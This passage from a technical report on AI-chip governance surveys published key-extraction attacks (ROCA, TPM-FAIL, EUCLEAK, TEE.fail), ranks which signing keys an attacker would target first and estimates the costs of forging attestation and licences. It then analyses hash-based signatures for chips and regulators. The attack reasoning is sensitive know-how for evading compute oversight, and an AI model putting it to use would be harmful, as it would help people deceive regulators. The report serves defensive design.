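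The table shows that a 4,096-bit key was weaker than a 3,072-bit one, because the software used a different shortcut for each range of lengths. A longer key is a safe substitute only if it makes the attack harder. Nobody has published whether this is true of the suspected weakness in elliptic curves, so the case for moving from P-256 to P-384 depends partly on trusting the NSA's advice.

The researchers found the flaw without seeing Infineon's code. They noticed odd statistical patterns in a large collection of smart-card keys, according to *Vulnerable RSA generation CVE-2017-15361*, the public notice from their research centre, CRoCS. An ordinary laptop could recognise a weak key in microseconds, which helped defenders find the keys they had to replace and attackers find targets. Weak elliptic-curve keys would be just as easy to find, because a certificate states which curve its key uses.

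ROCA also affected TPMs. Nemec and colleagues found weak keys in 10 of the 41 laptop models they tested. A TPM's endorsement key, which proves that the chip is genuine, is permanent. An attacker who calculated it could forge reports about the laptop's software. Computer makers including HP and Lenovo released updates, but fixing the key generator does not by itself replace a permanent key. Nemec and colleagues thought replacing the TPM alone was almost impossible and expected organisations to replace whole laptops.

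One discovery exposed every chip that used the software, but an attacker still had to pay to recover each key separately. At about $20,000 per key, recovering keys for 2,400 chips would have cost $48 million. Elliptic curves may offer less protection against bulk attacks because an attacker can reuse work from one key on others. Recovering 2,400 keys on the same curve takes only about 49 times as much work as recovering one.

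### How Estonia repaired 760,000 identity cards

Estonians use their identity cards to sign contracts and log in to almost 5,000 public and private services. Nemec and colleagues sampled the keys of 130,152 citizens and found that 55% were weak. Recovering one key from each of the 760,000 cards that Estonia eventually blocked would have cost about $15 billion, but an attacker could have chosen to target just a few valuable people.

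The researchers told Infineon about the flaw on 1 February 2017, but the Estonian authorities did not hear of it until 30 August, when the researchers told them. The Estonian Information System Authority complains in *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) that neither Infineon's customers further up the supply chain nor the international warning systems had passed on the news. The Estonian newspaper Postimees reports that the authority had also received a tip from Austria, which had cancelled its own affected certificates, but that the authority at first decided the tip did not concern Estonian cards.

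*Solving the Estonian ID-card Case*, by Cybernetica, a company that worked on the repair, estimates that replacing all the cards would have taken at least a year. Instead, engineers updated the existing cards to stop using RSA and sign with the elliptic curve P-384, which the chips already supported. Cards issued from 25 October, eight weeks after the researchers' warning, contained the new certificates, according to the Estonian bank LHV's *Important information for ID-card users*.

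In early November the government blocked the old certificates until the cards' owners installed the update. About 35,000 people who needed their cards for work, such as doctors and officials, had already received it, according to Global Voices' *Identity Theft Risk Prompts Estonia to Block the Certificates* (2017). Everyone else could update from home until the end of March 2018. The repair took seven months from the warning to Estonia and 14 months from the first report to Infineon.

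Estonia could move this quickly because of earlier decisions. The cards supported more than one algorithm and could be updated remotely, although the update system struggled with so many cards at once. Estonia's mobile-phone identity scheme had switched to elliptic curves years before, so most software that checked signatures could already handle them. Estonia also time-stamped all legally binding signatures, which Cybernetica says kept old documents valid.

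AI chips would be easier to update than Estonia's ID cards in one respect, because a few data-centre operators control large numbers of them. But a chip owner who was forging reports would have a reason to keep the weak keys, which Estonian cardholders did not. A regulator would therefore have to reject signatures made with those keys, as Estonia did.

The attack also became easier soon after publication. CERT-EU published *RSA Key Generation Prone to Factorization Attack* (2017), a warning to European Union institutions, on 17 October and revised it three weeks later because of reports of more efficient methods. Cybernetica puts one improvement at 5% to 25%. Even this modest gain is a reason to treat the first published estimate of the effort an attack requires as an upper limit.

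### Keys recovered from certified chips

Two later cases involved chips that generated good elliptic-curve keys but leaked them while signing. In *TPM-FAIL* (2019), Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues recovered 256-bit keys from two kinds of TPM by timing how long they took to sign messages. The attack needed about 1,300 signatures and less than two minutes for Intel's TPM, and fewer than 40,000 signatures for a chip from STMicroelectronics. The researchers also recovered a key over a local network by timing 45,000 logins.

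An attacker therefore didn't always need physical access to the device. But the attack would be easier for a chip owner who wanted to deceive a regulator, because the owner controls the computer and can take precise measurements.

Intel released a firmware update in November 2019, more than nine months after the researchers reported the flaw. STMicroelectronics took four months to produce a version that resisted the attack, but the version the researchers tested was a new chip, which would not in itself help people who had already bought the old one.

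The second case, EUCLEAK, required physical access. In *EUCLEAK*, Roche (2024) recovered the signing key of a YubiKey 5, a small device for logging in to websites, from the electromagnetic signals of its Infineon chip. This took a few minutes with the device and about a day of computing, which Roche thinks an attacker could reduce to less than an hour. The equipment cost €11,000, according to Candid.Technology's *Yubikey security keys found vulnerable to side-channel attacks*. Roche found the same leak in an Infineon TPM. The official record, GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2024-45678* (2024), also lists as affected the YubiHSM 2, a device organisations use to guard their signing keys.

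Yubico switched new YubiKeys to its own cryptographic software within three weeks of Roche's report because it had already been working on the change. But nobody can update a YubiKey's firmware after sale, so owners of older keys had to buy a replacement or accept the risk. Infineon had a working fix after about three months, but it had not yet passed a security evaluation when Roche published the findings in September 2024, as far as Roche's company, NinjaLab, knew.

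Roche also describes a way to detect a copied key without replacing the device. Some login systems require each signed message to contain a higher number than the last. If the original and a copy are both in use, one of them will eventually send a number that is too low, and the website can lock the account. A regulator could require AI chips to use the same kind of counter, but this would not catch a smuggler who kept the original chip from reporting.

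Certification missed all of these flaws. Infineon's weak RSA keys came from chips that had passed demanding US and international evaluations. The STMicroelectronics TPM was certified under rules that explicitly cover timing attacks. The flaw behind EUCLEAK went undetected for 14 years, through about 80 evaluations at the highest levels. Nemec and colleagues place some of the blame on the evaluation system, which scores a product higher if its design is hard for attackers to obtain. Such secrecy also keeps the design from independent researchers, who found the flaws in all three cases.

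A regulator should expect even less from certification if the algorithm itself is weak, because evaluators assume that an approved algorithm is strong and check only that the chip carries it out safely.

### Forged reports from fully trusted servers

The most relevant case for AI governance is TEE.fail, from October 2025, because it produced false attestation reports for AI servers. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built a device for less than $1,000 that observes data passing between a server's processor and its memory. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. They extracted the key that certifies a processor's attestation keys from an Intel server that was fully up to date and passed every check. They could then sign reports about software that was not running under Intel's protection.

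TEE.fail extended WireTap, an attack the researchers had disclosed four weeks earlier, to current servers. WireTap took less than 45 minutes but worked only on processors with an older type of memory, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum. On AMD's latest processors, the researchers extracted a signing key from a program inside a protected virtual machine, but did not report extracting AMD's own attestation key.

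The researchers also got past Nvidia's attestation without recovering any key from a GPU. They combined a genuine report from a GPU in another computer with a forged Intel report, and passed the checks while running AI software with no protection. If only 256-bit curves failed, a forger could do the same without opening a server. To prevent this, a verifier would need evidence, independent of the Intel report, that the GPU was in the server being checked.

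Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the company's protections were never meant to stop this type of physical attack. Intel has told the researchers that it cannot fix the memory encryption in current processors with an update. Issuing a new key would achieve little, because the processor's owner could extract that one too. AMD planned no fix either, and nobody had found evidence of criminals using the method, according to The Hacker News (2025).

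Some affected services now check that a processor is in a known cloud data centre, or accept only listed processors in places they trust. This makes sense for a customer who trusts Amazon or Google to guard the building. It would not help a regulator who suspects the data centre's operator, unless inspectors controlled access to the servers.

### What the attacker needed and what one success gave

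| | ROCA | TPM-Fail | EUCLEAK | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the attacker need the device in hand? | No | No, but needed to reach it over a network | Yes, for minutes | Yes |
| Cost | About $20,000 per 2,048-bit key | Two minutes of measurements for Intel's TPM | €11,000 of equipment | Under $1,000 of equipment |
| What one success gave | One key | One key | One key | One processor's key, which can certify others |
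| Had certification caught the flaw? | No | No | No | Manufacturers exclude such attacks |
| Could owners repair the device remotely? | Yes for Estonia's cards | Yes for Intel's version | No for older YubiKeys | No |

In all four cases, the first public evidence of the flaw came from researchers, not from a detected forgery. Perhaps nobody exploited the flaws, but a good forgery looks like a genuine signature, so the lack of known victims is only weak evidence of that. The same caution applies to the weaknesses that AI companies disclosed in December 2026.

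Physically extracting a key also appears to be much less expensive than breaking the cryptography. Garrett guesses that extracting one from a TPM costs a few tens of thousands of dollars at most, while the lowest public guess for breaking a 256-bit curve, Cook's, is $10 million. As long as that gap remains, an owner who wants one chip's key would probably do better to attack the hardware. A mathematical break would become more attractive for keys the attacker cannot physically reach, or for copying thousands of chips without leaving marks that an inspector might notice.

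### Repairs that relied on signatures

ROCA shows how a mathematical break might begin. The attacker works from public keys, the victims notice nothing, and the people who most need a warning may hear of it months late. It is a poor guide to the repair, though, because the flaw affected only keys made by one company's software. RSA keys generated elsewhere remained secure, and so did elliptic-curve keys generated on the same chips.

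The keys used to certify other keys were also sound. Nemec and colleagues found no weak keys in 173 root certificates that computers trust by default, 1,869 certificates below them, or the certificates that governments use to sign passports. Authorities could therefore sign replacement certificates and lists of cancelled ones, and everyone could check that these were genuine.

D'Onghia and Lioy describe the usual remedy for a stolen firmware-signing key, which is to revoke the old key and install firmware containing a new one. Both steps normally depend on a signature. If attackers could forge every signature a chip accepts, they could send it an update containing their own key, or a false notice revoking an honest owner's certificate.

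If only 256-bit curves failed, manufacturers could still follow Estonia's example and move to P-384 or RSA on chips that support them. But Garrett points out that TPMs sign much more slowly with RSA than with P-256. The slower replies would make location checks less precise.

Estonia's solution of replacing one algorithm with another would not work if a quantum computer broke both RSA and elliptic curves. Cybernetica advises governments to choose identity systems that can accept algorithms not yet invented. For an AI chip, this means installing a way to verify post-quantum updates while the old signatures still work.

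Otherwise, someone might have to visit each chip to enroll it again, whereas most Estonians could update their cards at home. If enrolling a chip again took as long as one of Shavit's inspections, 760 inspectors would need up to a year to cover 760,000 chips.

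## Which keys an attacker would go for first

An early quantum computer, or the attack that cryptographers suspect against 256-bit curves, could take weeks or cost millions of dollars to break each key. Attackers would then have to choose which keys to break, and a key that a million chips trust is worth far more to them than one that identifies a single chip. A regulator might therefore not have to re-enrol every chip at once.

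### How browser makers chose

Browser makers faced a similar choice in December 2026. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) confirms that Chrome's March 2027 deadline for dropping P-256 covers all keys belonging to certificate authorities (the companies that vouch for websites), including root keys. Google urges website owners to replace their P-256 keys too, but sets no deadline. Hurst's *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* (2026) counts 340 affected authority certificates, held by eight companies, and finds that about 23% of current website certificates depend on them.

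Hurst's *Where else does P-256 live?* (2026) infers from this rule that the attack is expensive. An authority's key can certify any website, so an attacker might spend a fortune on it, but few individual sites would be worth that much. If the attack were cheap, Hurst would have expected Chrome to block P-256 everywhere. Chrome may have spared the sites' own keys for another reason, though. About half of recent website certificates contain elliptic-curve keys, and rejecting those that use P-256 would have disrupted much of the web.

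Google did not explain why it singled out P-256. Martin notes in *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of ‘break’ circulate* (2026) that Google recommends replacement certificates that meet an older NSA standard, so it may only be following official guidance. But Google's own certificate authority issued about two-thirds of the affected certificates, so the rule burdens Google itself. Hurst, who founded that authority, at first doubted that the NSA's list pointed to a new weakness, but now thinks Chrome's rule supports Valsorda's reading.

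Mozilla, which makes Firefox, is also moving away from P-256 but has set no date. The German blog post *Die Kurve, die keiner nennt* (2026) quotes Mozilla's announcement. Mozilla's cryptographers say nobody has told them what the discoveries are, but they assume a major advance against at least one widely used system, which could be an "immediate but narrow threat" to valuable targets.

The web can change keys quickly because browsers decide which authorities to trust, new website certificates last at most 200 days, and every browser already accepts P-384 and RSA. A regulator could also decide which keys to trust, but a chip's identity key may last as long as the chip, and a chip that checks licences or firmware may support only one algorithm.

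The system that US phone carriers use to sign caller ID is a closer parallel. Hurst found that 16 of the system's 19 root certificates use P-256 and remain valid until 2035 or later. Carriers cannot switch until all their equipment can check a second kind of signature.

### Ranking the keys

Hurst judges a key's value to an attacker by how much its signatures cover and how long the key lasts, and puts the keys that device makers use to sign start-up software in the same class as certificate authorities' keys. For AI chips, it also matters whether the attacker can get the public key, whether anyone can replace the key after the chips are sold, and whether anyone would notice a forgery. The table ranks the keys assuming all are equally hard to break, and its last column shows where that assumption fails.

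| Key, most attractive first | What it controls | Where an attacker finds the public key | How long it lasts | Can anyone replace it in the field? | Would anyone notice a forgery? | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manufacturer's firmware key | All chips that accept its firmware | In a firmware file | Often the chip's life | Only if the chip accepts another key | Not if the chip stays offline | Varies |
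| 2. Regulator's licence key | All chips in the scheme | In firmware or mask ROM | Possibly the chip's life | Yes in firmware, no in mask ROM | Perhaps in an inspection | Not yet chosen |
| 3. Manufacturer's root key | All its chip certificates | In a published certificate | Often decades | Yes, on verifiers' servers | Only by checking a list of real chips | Nvidia probably P-384, Intel generally P-256, AMD RSA |
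| 4. Manufacturer's intermediate key | Often one product family | In a published certificate | Years | Yes, on verifiers' servers | Only by checking a list of real chips | As for the root key |
| 5. Time-stamping key | All records that rely on its stamps | In a published certificate | Years | Yes, but old stamps need renewal | Only with other dated evidence | Often RSA |
| 6. Log operator's key | One log | Published by the operator | The log's life | Yes, by starting a new log | Yes, with an old tree head | Often P-256 |
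| 7. Chip's identity key | One chip | In the chip's certificate | Often the chip's life | Only in some designs | Perhaps, if the real chip also replies | Nvidia P-384, older TPMs P-256 or RSA |

An attacker would go for the firmware key first, because forged firmware can permanently remove a licence check and falsify a usage log. Firmware keys are also already in use, whereas no regulator has a licence key yet. The main drawback for the attacker is that a genuine chip would report the altered firmware's hash during attestation. If the chip has an embedded off-switch, the attacker would go for the licence key first, because forged firmware cannot bypass the switch.

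A root key is worth at least as much as an intermediate key, because it can certify new intermediates. The difference grows if the manufacturer uses many intermediates, as certificate authorities do to limit the damage from losing one. Long lifetimes add to a root key's value. Mozilla stops trusting a root key for websites once it is more than 15 years old, according to its *CA/Root CA Lifecycles*. Intel's root certificate for TDX quotes dates from 2018 and expires at the end of 2049.

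Forged website certificates are easier to spot than forged chip certificates. Since early 2025, Firefox on desktop computers has accepted a website certificate only with receipts from public logs, normally two, according to Keeler's *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms* (2025). Website owners can search those logs for certificates they never requested. However, many logs sign their receipts with P-256, so an attacker who could break three keys, the certificate issuer's and two logs', could forge a certificate and both receipts. Chip manufacturers keep no comparable public logs, and the regulator an attacker wants to fool may be the only person who sees the certificate for a nonexistent chip.

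The ranking depends on what the attacker wants. A government that wanted to accuse a rival of breaking a treaty might need only one of the rival's identity keys, and might value that key more than one that unlocks thousands of chips.

### Hiding the public key

Shor's algorithm needs the public key. Some chips store only a hash of the public key that checks firmware, because the hash takes up less space. This protects spare keys but not a key in use, since the firmware file must include the full public key for the chip to check. If a manufacturer fuses the hashes of three unused keys into a chip and keeps the public keys secret, an attacker cannot run Shor's algorithm on any of them until the manufacturer releases an update signed with one of those keys.

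A regulator could use the same idea for licences. The chip would store the hashes of several public keys, each valid for 52 consecutive licence numbers, and the regulator would reveal each key only when its numbers came into use. With weekly licences, a forger would have to break a new key every year. New chips would have to start at the current number, or the forger could use an old key on them. The scheme would still fail if the forger could replace the firmware that enforces it.

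Hiding identity keys is less useful. A regulator could store hashes of the chips' public keys in its registry, so that a thief who copied the registry wouldn't learn the keys. But the chip's owner, who is the main suspect, can read the public key from the chip's certificate.

int08h asks what the suspected attack on P-256 needs besides the public key. If it needs many signatures from one key, a root key that has signed only a few certificates would be fairly safe, while a licence key that signs a million licences a week would be badly exposed.

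The attack might instead rely on a huge table that the attacker computes once. That would be much worse for identity keys, because all P-256 keys share a curve and starting point, so one table could help break them all. Logjam, a 2015 attack on an older method of agreeing on secret keys, worked similarly. After a week of preparation for one 512-bit group of numbers, its discoverers could recover each secret in that group in about a minute. RSA keys have no shared group to prepare for, since each depends on a different product of primes.

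### What one key would cost

Cook's rough estimate, based on a rumour, is that the electricity needed to break a 256-bit key would cost $10 million to $1 billion, with a middle figure of about $100 million. Hardware would cost extra. For comparison, $100 million would buy about 3,300 AI chips at $30,000 each, roughly what an H100 sold for when it was new.

| What the attacker recovers | Chips affected | Cost per chip at $10 million a key | At $100 million a key | At $1 billion a key |
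|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence key, used on every chip in the scheme | 1,000,000 | $10 | $100 | $1,000 |
| Licence key, used on one smuggler's chips | 2,400 | $4,200 | $42,000 | $420,000 |
| Identity keys, if the attacker can share work between them | 2,400 | $200,000 | $2 million | $20 million |
| One chip's identity key | 1 | $10 million | $100 million | $1 billion |

The third row assumes that recovering 2,400 keys takes 49 times as much computation as recovering one, as it does with the best published attack. Nobody has said whether the suspected attack would reduce the work per key by as much.

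A government with a million locked chips, worth $30 billion, could unlock them for at most about 3% of their price. The smuggler's 2,400 chips are worth $72 million, so breaking the licence key would be profitable only if the cost were near the bottom of Cook's range. But the smuggler could buy forged licences from someone who had already recovered the key. At $1,000 per chip, the seller would have to sell licences for 100,000 chips to earn back $100 million.

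Spending $10 million to recover one identity key and impersonate a single chip makes no financial sense, because the same money would buy more than 300 new chips. Cook quotes similar advice from the Bitcoin researcher Justin Drake, who told people holding less than $10 million that they did not need to act yet.

That would change if the attack improved, since each bit of security lost halves the cost. The cost of breaking an identity key would fall from $100 million to the price of a chip if about 12 more bits were lost, leaving around 73 bits of security. Cook's full range puts this point between 70 and 77 bits. Even then, physically extracting the key might be cheaper for an owner.

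These prices don't apply to Nvidia's P-384 keys. If the same rumour is right, breaking one would take about seven trillion times as much work as breaking a P-256 key. Among keys already in use, Intel's root key for TDX quotes is a more likely target, because it uses P-256 and is used to authenticate every server that produces those quotes.

### How many keys could fall in a year

Cook's estimate also gives a rough idea of how long the attack might take. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, $100 million buys a billion kilowatt-hours, which a one-gigawatt data centre would use in about 42 days. The full range is four days to 14 months, assuming the data centre had hardware suited to the attack.

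Gidney estimated in 2025 that a quantum computer could recover a 2,048-bit RSA key in under a week. Elliptic-curve keys are much shorter, so such a machine might recover one in hours or even minutes. The table shows how many keys one data centre or quantum computer could recover, working on them one at a time.

| Time per key | Keys in a year | Time for 2,400 keys | Time for 1 million keys |
|---|---|---|---|
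| 42 days | 9 | about 270 years | about 114,000 years |
| 1 week | 52 | 46 years | about 19,000 years |
| 1 hour | 8,760 | 100 days | 114 years |
| 10 minutes | about 52,600 | 17 days | 19 years |

An attacker who broke one identity key per week could hide only 52 chips a year, worth about $1.6 million. A regulator tracking a million chips would then miscount by about 0.005%. Remote attestation and location checks would therefore remain useful for measuring large fleets, though the regulator could no longer be certain about any particular chip. But at 10 minutes per key, the attacker could hide all 2,400 chips in under three weeks.

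Giving each chip its own key delays an attacker this long only if the keys above it are stronger. If Nvidia, Intel and AMD each had one root key and one firmware key, and all six were weak enough to break, a machine that took a week per key could recover them in six weeks. The attacker would then not need the million identity keys.

Manufacturers can strengthen the certificate keys without modifying the chips. Nvidia, for example, could sign new certificates for its existing GPUs' public keys with ML-DSA and publish them online, and regulators could then reject the old certificates. A forger would have to go back to attacking chips one by one. But Nvidia would need a reliable list of the genuine public keys, because if a forger slipped a key onto the list and Nvidia signed it, an invented chip would have a valid new certificate. Firmware keys are harder to protect this way, since the chip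 has to accept the replacement.

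## Replacing chip signatures with hash-based ones

Hash functions alone are enough to build a public-key signature. Such a signature would remain secure against both a large quantum computer and a new attack on elliptic curves, because a forger would have to reverse a hash. But it is much larger than an elliptic-curve signature, and in the most compact schemes each key can sign only a fixed number of messages. Before choosing a scheme, a designer therefore has to estimate how many signatures a chip or a regulator will make.

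### A key that signs one message

The basic building block is a key that can safely sign only once. *Recommendation for Stateful Hash-Based Signature Schemes* (Cooper, Apon and colleagues, 2020), the US standard SP 800-208, builds this key from chains of hashes.

Suppose the message is a single digit from 0 to 3. The chip picks a random secret *x* and hashes it three times, which gives *H*(*x*), *H*<sup>2</sup>(*x*) and *H*<sup>3</sup>(*x*). It publishes *H*<sup>3</sup>(*x*) as the public key. To sign the digit 1, the chip reveals *H*(*x*), and the regulator hashes that twice and checks that the result is *H*<sup>3</sup>(*x*).

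Anyone can hash forwards, so a forger who sees *H*(*x*) can compute *H*<sup>2</sup>(*x*), which would sign the digit 2. To prevent this, the chip also signs a check digit, equal to 3 minus the message, with a second secret *y*. For the message 1, the check digit is 2, so the chip reveals *H*<sup>2</sup>(*y*). A forger changing the message to 2 would need to sign the check digit 1, and so have to work backwards from *H*<sup>2</sup>(*y*) to *H*(*y*).

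A real signature covers a SHA-256 hash, usually written as 64 digits from 0 to 15, plus three check digits. Each of these 67 digits has its own chain and adds one 32-byte value to the signature, for a total of 2,144 bytes.

### Many one-time keys under one public key

LMS and XMSS, the two schemes in SP 800-208, generate many one-time key pairs and put the public keys in a Merkle tree. The tree's top value is the long-term public key. A signature consists of a one-time signature, the number of the key that made it, and the inclusion proof for that key. A tree of height 20 holds 2<sup>20</sup> (1,048,576) keys, and its inclusion proof adds 640 bytes. The signer can generate all the private keys from one short secret, so storing them takes almost no space.

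XMSS and LMS differ mainly in how they hash. XMSS computes two extra hashes at each step of a chain to mask the input, so checking a signature takes longer. LMS also lets the designer choose the chain length. Using chains of 256 steps instead of 16 shortens a height-20 signature from 2,828 bytes to 1,772, but checking it takes about eight times as many hashes. *Stateful Hash-Based Signature (SHBS) Benchmark Data for XMSS and LMS* (Romansky, Mazzuchi and Sarkani, 2025) compiles measurements to help designers compare such options.

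SP 800-208 also allows hashes truncated to 192 bits, which would shrink the LMS signature further, to 1,140 bytes. But a dishonest signer could then find two messages with the same hash in about 2<sup>96</sup> attempts. A manufacturer with enormous computing resources could show a regulator one version of its firmware and install another with the same signature. If the signer might be dishonest, the full 256 bits are worth the extra space.

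### Signing without keeping count

An LMS or XMSS signer must keep a record of which keys it has used. SLH-DSA doesn't need this record because it chooses from so many keys that repeats are rare, and its keys stay secure even if a few repeats occur.

SLH-DSA-128s, the version with the smallest signatures, has 2<sup>63</sup> of these keys, each with 14 sets of 4,096 secrets. The hash of the message selects one secret from each set, and the signer reveals those 14. To forge a signature after seeing one, an attacker would need a message whose hash selects the same 14 secrets. The chance that a given message does so is 4,096<sup>−14</sup>, or 2<sup>−168</sup>. If the same key had signed eight messages, the attacker would know up to eight secrets in each set, and the chance would be at most (8/4,096)<sup>14</sup>, or 2<sup>−126</sup>.

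Seven layers of trees connect all these keys to a single public key. There are too many trees to store, so the signer rebuilds the ones it needs for each signature. According to NIST, this takes 2.2 million hash calls, or about 0.2 seconds on a 3.1 GHz server processor.

The table compares the schemes. The hash counts are averages estimated from each scheme's parameters, except for NIST's figure for signing with SLH-DSA. The hash counts for signing with LMS and XMSS are for a signer that has stored the tree.

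| Scheme | Public key | Signature | Work to sign | Work to check | Signatures per key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA, P-256 | 64 bytes | 64 bytes | under 1 ms | under 1 ms | no practical limit |
| ML-DSA-44 (smallest) | 1,312 bytes | 2,420 bytes | under 1 ms | under 1 ms | no practical limit |
| ML-DSA-87 (largest) | 2,592 bytes | 4,627 bytes | under 1 ms | under 1 ms | no practical limit |
| LMS, height 20, 16-step chains | 56 bytes | 2,828 bytes | 500 hashes | 530 hashes | 1,048,576 |
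| LMS, height 20, 256-step chains | 56 bytes | 1,772 bytes | 4,200 hashes | 4,500 hashes | 1,048,576 |
| XMSS, height 20 | 68 bytes | 2,820 bytes | 1,500 hashes | 1,900 hashes | 1,048,576 |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 32 bytes | 7,856 bytes | 2.2 million hashes | 2,100 hashes | 2<sup>64</sup> |

A server can compute about ten million hashes a second on one processor core, so even 4,500 hashes take less than a millisecond. Creating the key is the slow part of LMS, because the signer has to compute every chain in the tree. Key creation takes about 100 seconds for a tree of height 20 and almost an hour for height 25.

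ML-DSA looks better than SLH-DSA on size and speed, but its security also depends on lattice problems, which cryptographers have studied for less time than hashes. Ericsson's *Comments on SP 800-230 IPD (Additional SLH-DSA Parameter Sets)* (2026) points out that some European agencies want ML-DSA paired with an older algorithm during the transition, while no government asks for this with SLH-DSA. The lattice attack that Anthropic published in November 2026 does not threaten ML-DSA, but it is a reason for extra caution with keys that nobody can replace.

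SLH-DSA signatures may get smaller. *Smaller Sphincs+* (Fluhrer and Dang, 2024) explains that NIST had asked for full security up to 2<sup>64</sup> signatures per key, which many users will never need. In April 2026, *Additional SLH-DSA Parameter Sets for Limited Signature Use Cases* (Moody and Dang, 2026) proposed six versions limited to 2<sup>24</sup> signatures, or about 16.8 million. NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* page still listed the proposal as a draft in August, so designers cannot yet count on it.

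The smallest proposed signature is 3,856 bytes and takes only 311 hashes to check, according to *An implementation optimization for SP800-230 and different parameter sets* (Fluhrer, 2026). Signing takes 1.46 billion hashes, or 307 million if the signer stores 4 kilobytes of the tree. On the server in NIST's test, signing would take more than two minutes without the stored data and about half a minute with it. A manufacturer could accept that delay when signing firmware, but it would probably be too long for a chip answering a regulator.

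### How a one-time key gets used twice

The example with digits from 0 to 3 shows why reusing a key is dangerous. When the chip signed the message 1, it revealed *H*(*x*) and *H*<sup>2</sup>(*y*). If it then signs the message 3 with the same key, the check digit is 0, so it reveals *H*<sup>3</sup>(*x*) and *y*. A forger can hash *H*(*x*) to get *H*<sup>2</sup>(*x*) and hash *y* to get *H*(*y*). Those two values sign the message 2, which the chip never approved. With real signatures the forger has to search for a message whose digits fit, but Cooper and colleagues warn that two signatures from the same key make the search feasible.

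SLH-DSA tolerates misuse much better. Fluhrer calculates that the smallest proposed version would still have 112 bits of security after about 160 million signatures, more than nine times its signing limit.

The signer's record of which keys it has used is called its state, and ordinary events can set it back:

- **Power loss.** Many operating systems delay writing data to permanent storage. If the signer releases a signature and loses power before it has saved the new count, it will use the same key again after restarting.
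- **Restored backups.** A server restored from last week's backup also gets last week's count, and will reuse every key it has used since.
- **Cloned memory.** If an operator copies a virtual machine, both copies continue from the same count and sign different messages with the same keys.

An AI chip's owner would also have a motive to cause reuse. The owner controls the power supply and could cut it just after the chip released a report, then restart the chip and request another report with a different nonce. If the AI chip kept its count in a separate memory chip, the owner could copy that chip's contents and write them back later. The AI chip therefore has to keep the count in internal memory that nobody can reset.

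One-way fuses would meet that requirement, but they are scarce, so each would have to cover a block of keys. At every start-up, the chip would burn one fuse to reserve 16,384 keys, count through them in ordinary memory, and abandon any left when the power went off. Sixty-four fuses would cover a height-20 tree, but then the chip could start only 64 times. A counter that increases every time the chip reads it would be more practical, and some security hardware already has one.

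### What SP 800-208 requires

The standard restricts where signing can happen to prevent reuse. Cooper and colleagues require the signer to create its keys and signatures inside a tamper-resistant hardware module that has passed a US government evaluation. The module must save its new count in permanent memory before it releases a signature or accepts another request, and it must never export private keys, even in encrypted form. Anyone can still check signatures with ordinary software.

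SP 800-208's ban on exporting keys conflicts with Petrie's advice to regulators. If a regulator lost its only licence key, every chip that relied on it would eventually stop, so Petrie recommends encrypted backups in several places. Under the ban, the regulator would instead need several keys in different modules, and chips that accept any of them.

It could also spread one key over several modules by using two layers of trees, in which the one-time keys of a top tree sign the top values of lower trees. Cooper and colleagues give the example of an organisation that needs at most 10,000 signatures. It creates a top tree and ten lower trees in one module, and ten more lower trees in another. Each lower tree holds 1,024 keys, so either module could produce all 10,000 signatures if the other failed. After the top tree has signed all 20 lower trees, nobody needs its private key again.

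A regulator planning to use layered trees has to store the top tree's signatures instead of recomputing them. An attacker who disturbed the hardware during a recomputation could make it sign a corrupted value with the same key, although signing the same value twice is harmless in theory. The standard therefore allows only one signature on each lower tree's top value. This precaution matters even more for a chip whose owner can tamper with its voltage.

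NIST's *Stateful Hash-Based Signatures* page reports that the rules are being revised to allow key export while limiting the risks. *Making Stateful Hash-Based Signatures Usable* (2026), from the cryptography conference ICMC, announces a talk on how the present limits make the schemes "much less practical to use". Ericsson's cryptographers would like NIST to go further and recommend stateless signatures in general.

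### A chip's signature budget

A chip that attests once a minute for five years makes 60 × 24 × 365 × 5 = 2,628,000 signatures. A height-20 tree allows 1,048,576 signatures, so the chip would run out after about 728 days. At one signature a second, it would need about 158 million signatures over the five years.

| Tree | Signatures | Lasts at one a minute | Lasts at one a second |
|---|---|---|---|
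| Height 10 | 1,024 | 17 hours | 17 minutes |
| Height 20 | 1,048,576 | 728 days | 12 days |
| Height 25 (LMS only) | 33,554,432 | 64 years | 388 days |
| Two layers of height 15 (LMS only) | 1,073,741,824 | about 2,000 years | 34 years |

A height-25 tree would be enough for one report a minute, and its signatures are only 160 bytes longer than those of a height-20 tree. But creating each chip's key at the factory would take almost an hour of server time, or longer on a slow security processor.

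With two layers of height 15, the chip creates only two small trees at the start, which takes a few seconds on a server. At one signature a second, it would need a new lower tree every nine hours. Each signature must include the top tree's signature on the lower one, which brings the total to about 5,400 bytes, larger than a signature from the largest version of ML-DSA.

Batching avoids the need for a larger key. The chip collects reports, puts their hashes in a Merkle tree, and signs only the root. If it made one report a second and signed once a minute, each batch would hold 60 reports, and the five-year total would fall from 158 million signatures to 2,628,000. Each report would also need an inclusion proof of six hashes, or 192 bytes. Signing once an hour would cut the total to 43,800 signatures, which a height-20 tree could easily supply, but would increase the inclusion proof to 384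 bytes.

Batching adds delay. A regulator who collects usage totals every month can wait an hour for a signature, but a cloud customer waiting to send a model to a protected GPU cannot. Batching is also too slow for location checks, in which a landmark times a chip's reply to limit how far away the chip can be. Even a single SLH-DSA signature, which takes 0.2 seconds, would add 20,000 km to that limit, or half the distance around the world. ML-DSA is fast enough for these replies and doesn't require the chip to count its signatures.

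### A regulator's signature budget

A regulator would need far more signatures to license embedded off-switches, in which every block on a chip checks its own licence. Petrie assumes 1,000 blocks per chip, a million chips, and two licences per block per day for five years. That makes 3.65 × 10<sup>12</sup> licences, although the paper gives 36 × 10<sup>12</sup>. The larger number would be right for 10,000 blocks per chip, which Petrie uses elsewhere.

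Even the smaller total means signing two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. A height-25 tree would run out of signatures in under 25 minutes. SLH-DSA-128s has enough signatures, but making them would occupy more than 4,600 processor cores around the clock. A few servers could sign at this rate with ML-DSA. However, a circuit that checks ML-DSA signatures would probably be much larger than one that only computes hashes, and each chip would need thousands of copies of the circuit.

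Batching reduces the regulator's budget to one signature a day:

1. Every block sends its nonces to the regulator.
2. The regulator hashes each nonce together with its usage allowance and builds a Merkle tree from the day's two billion licences.
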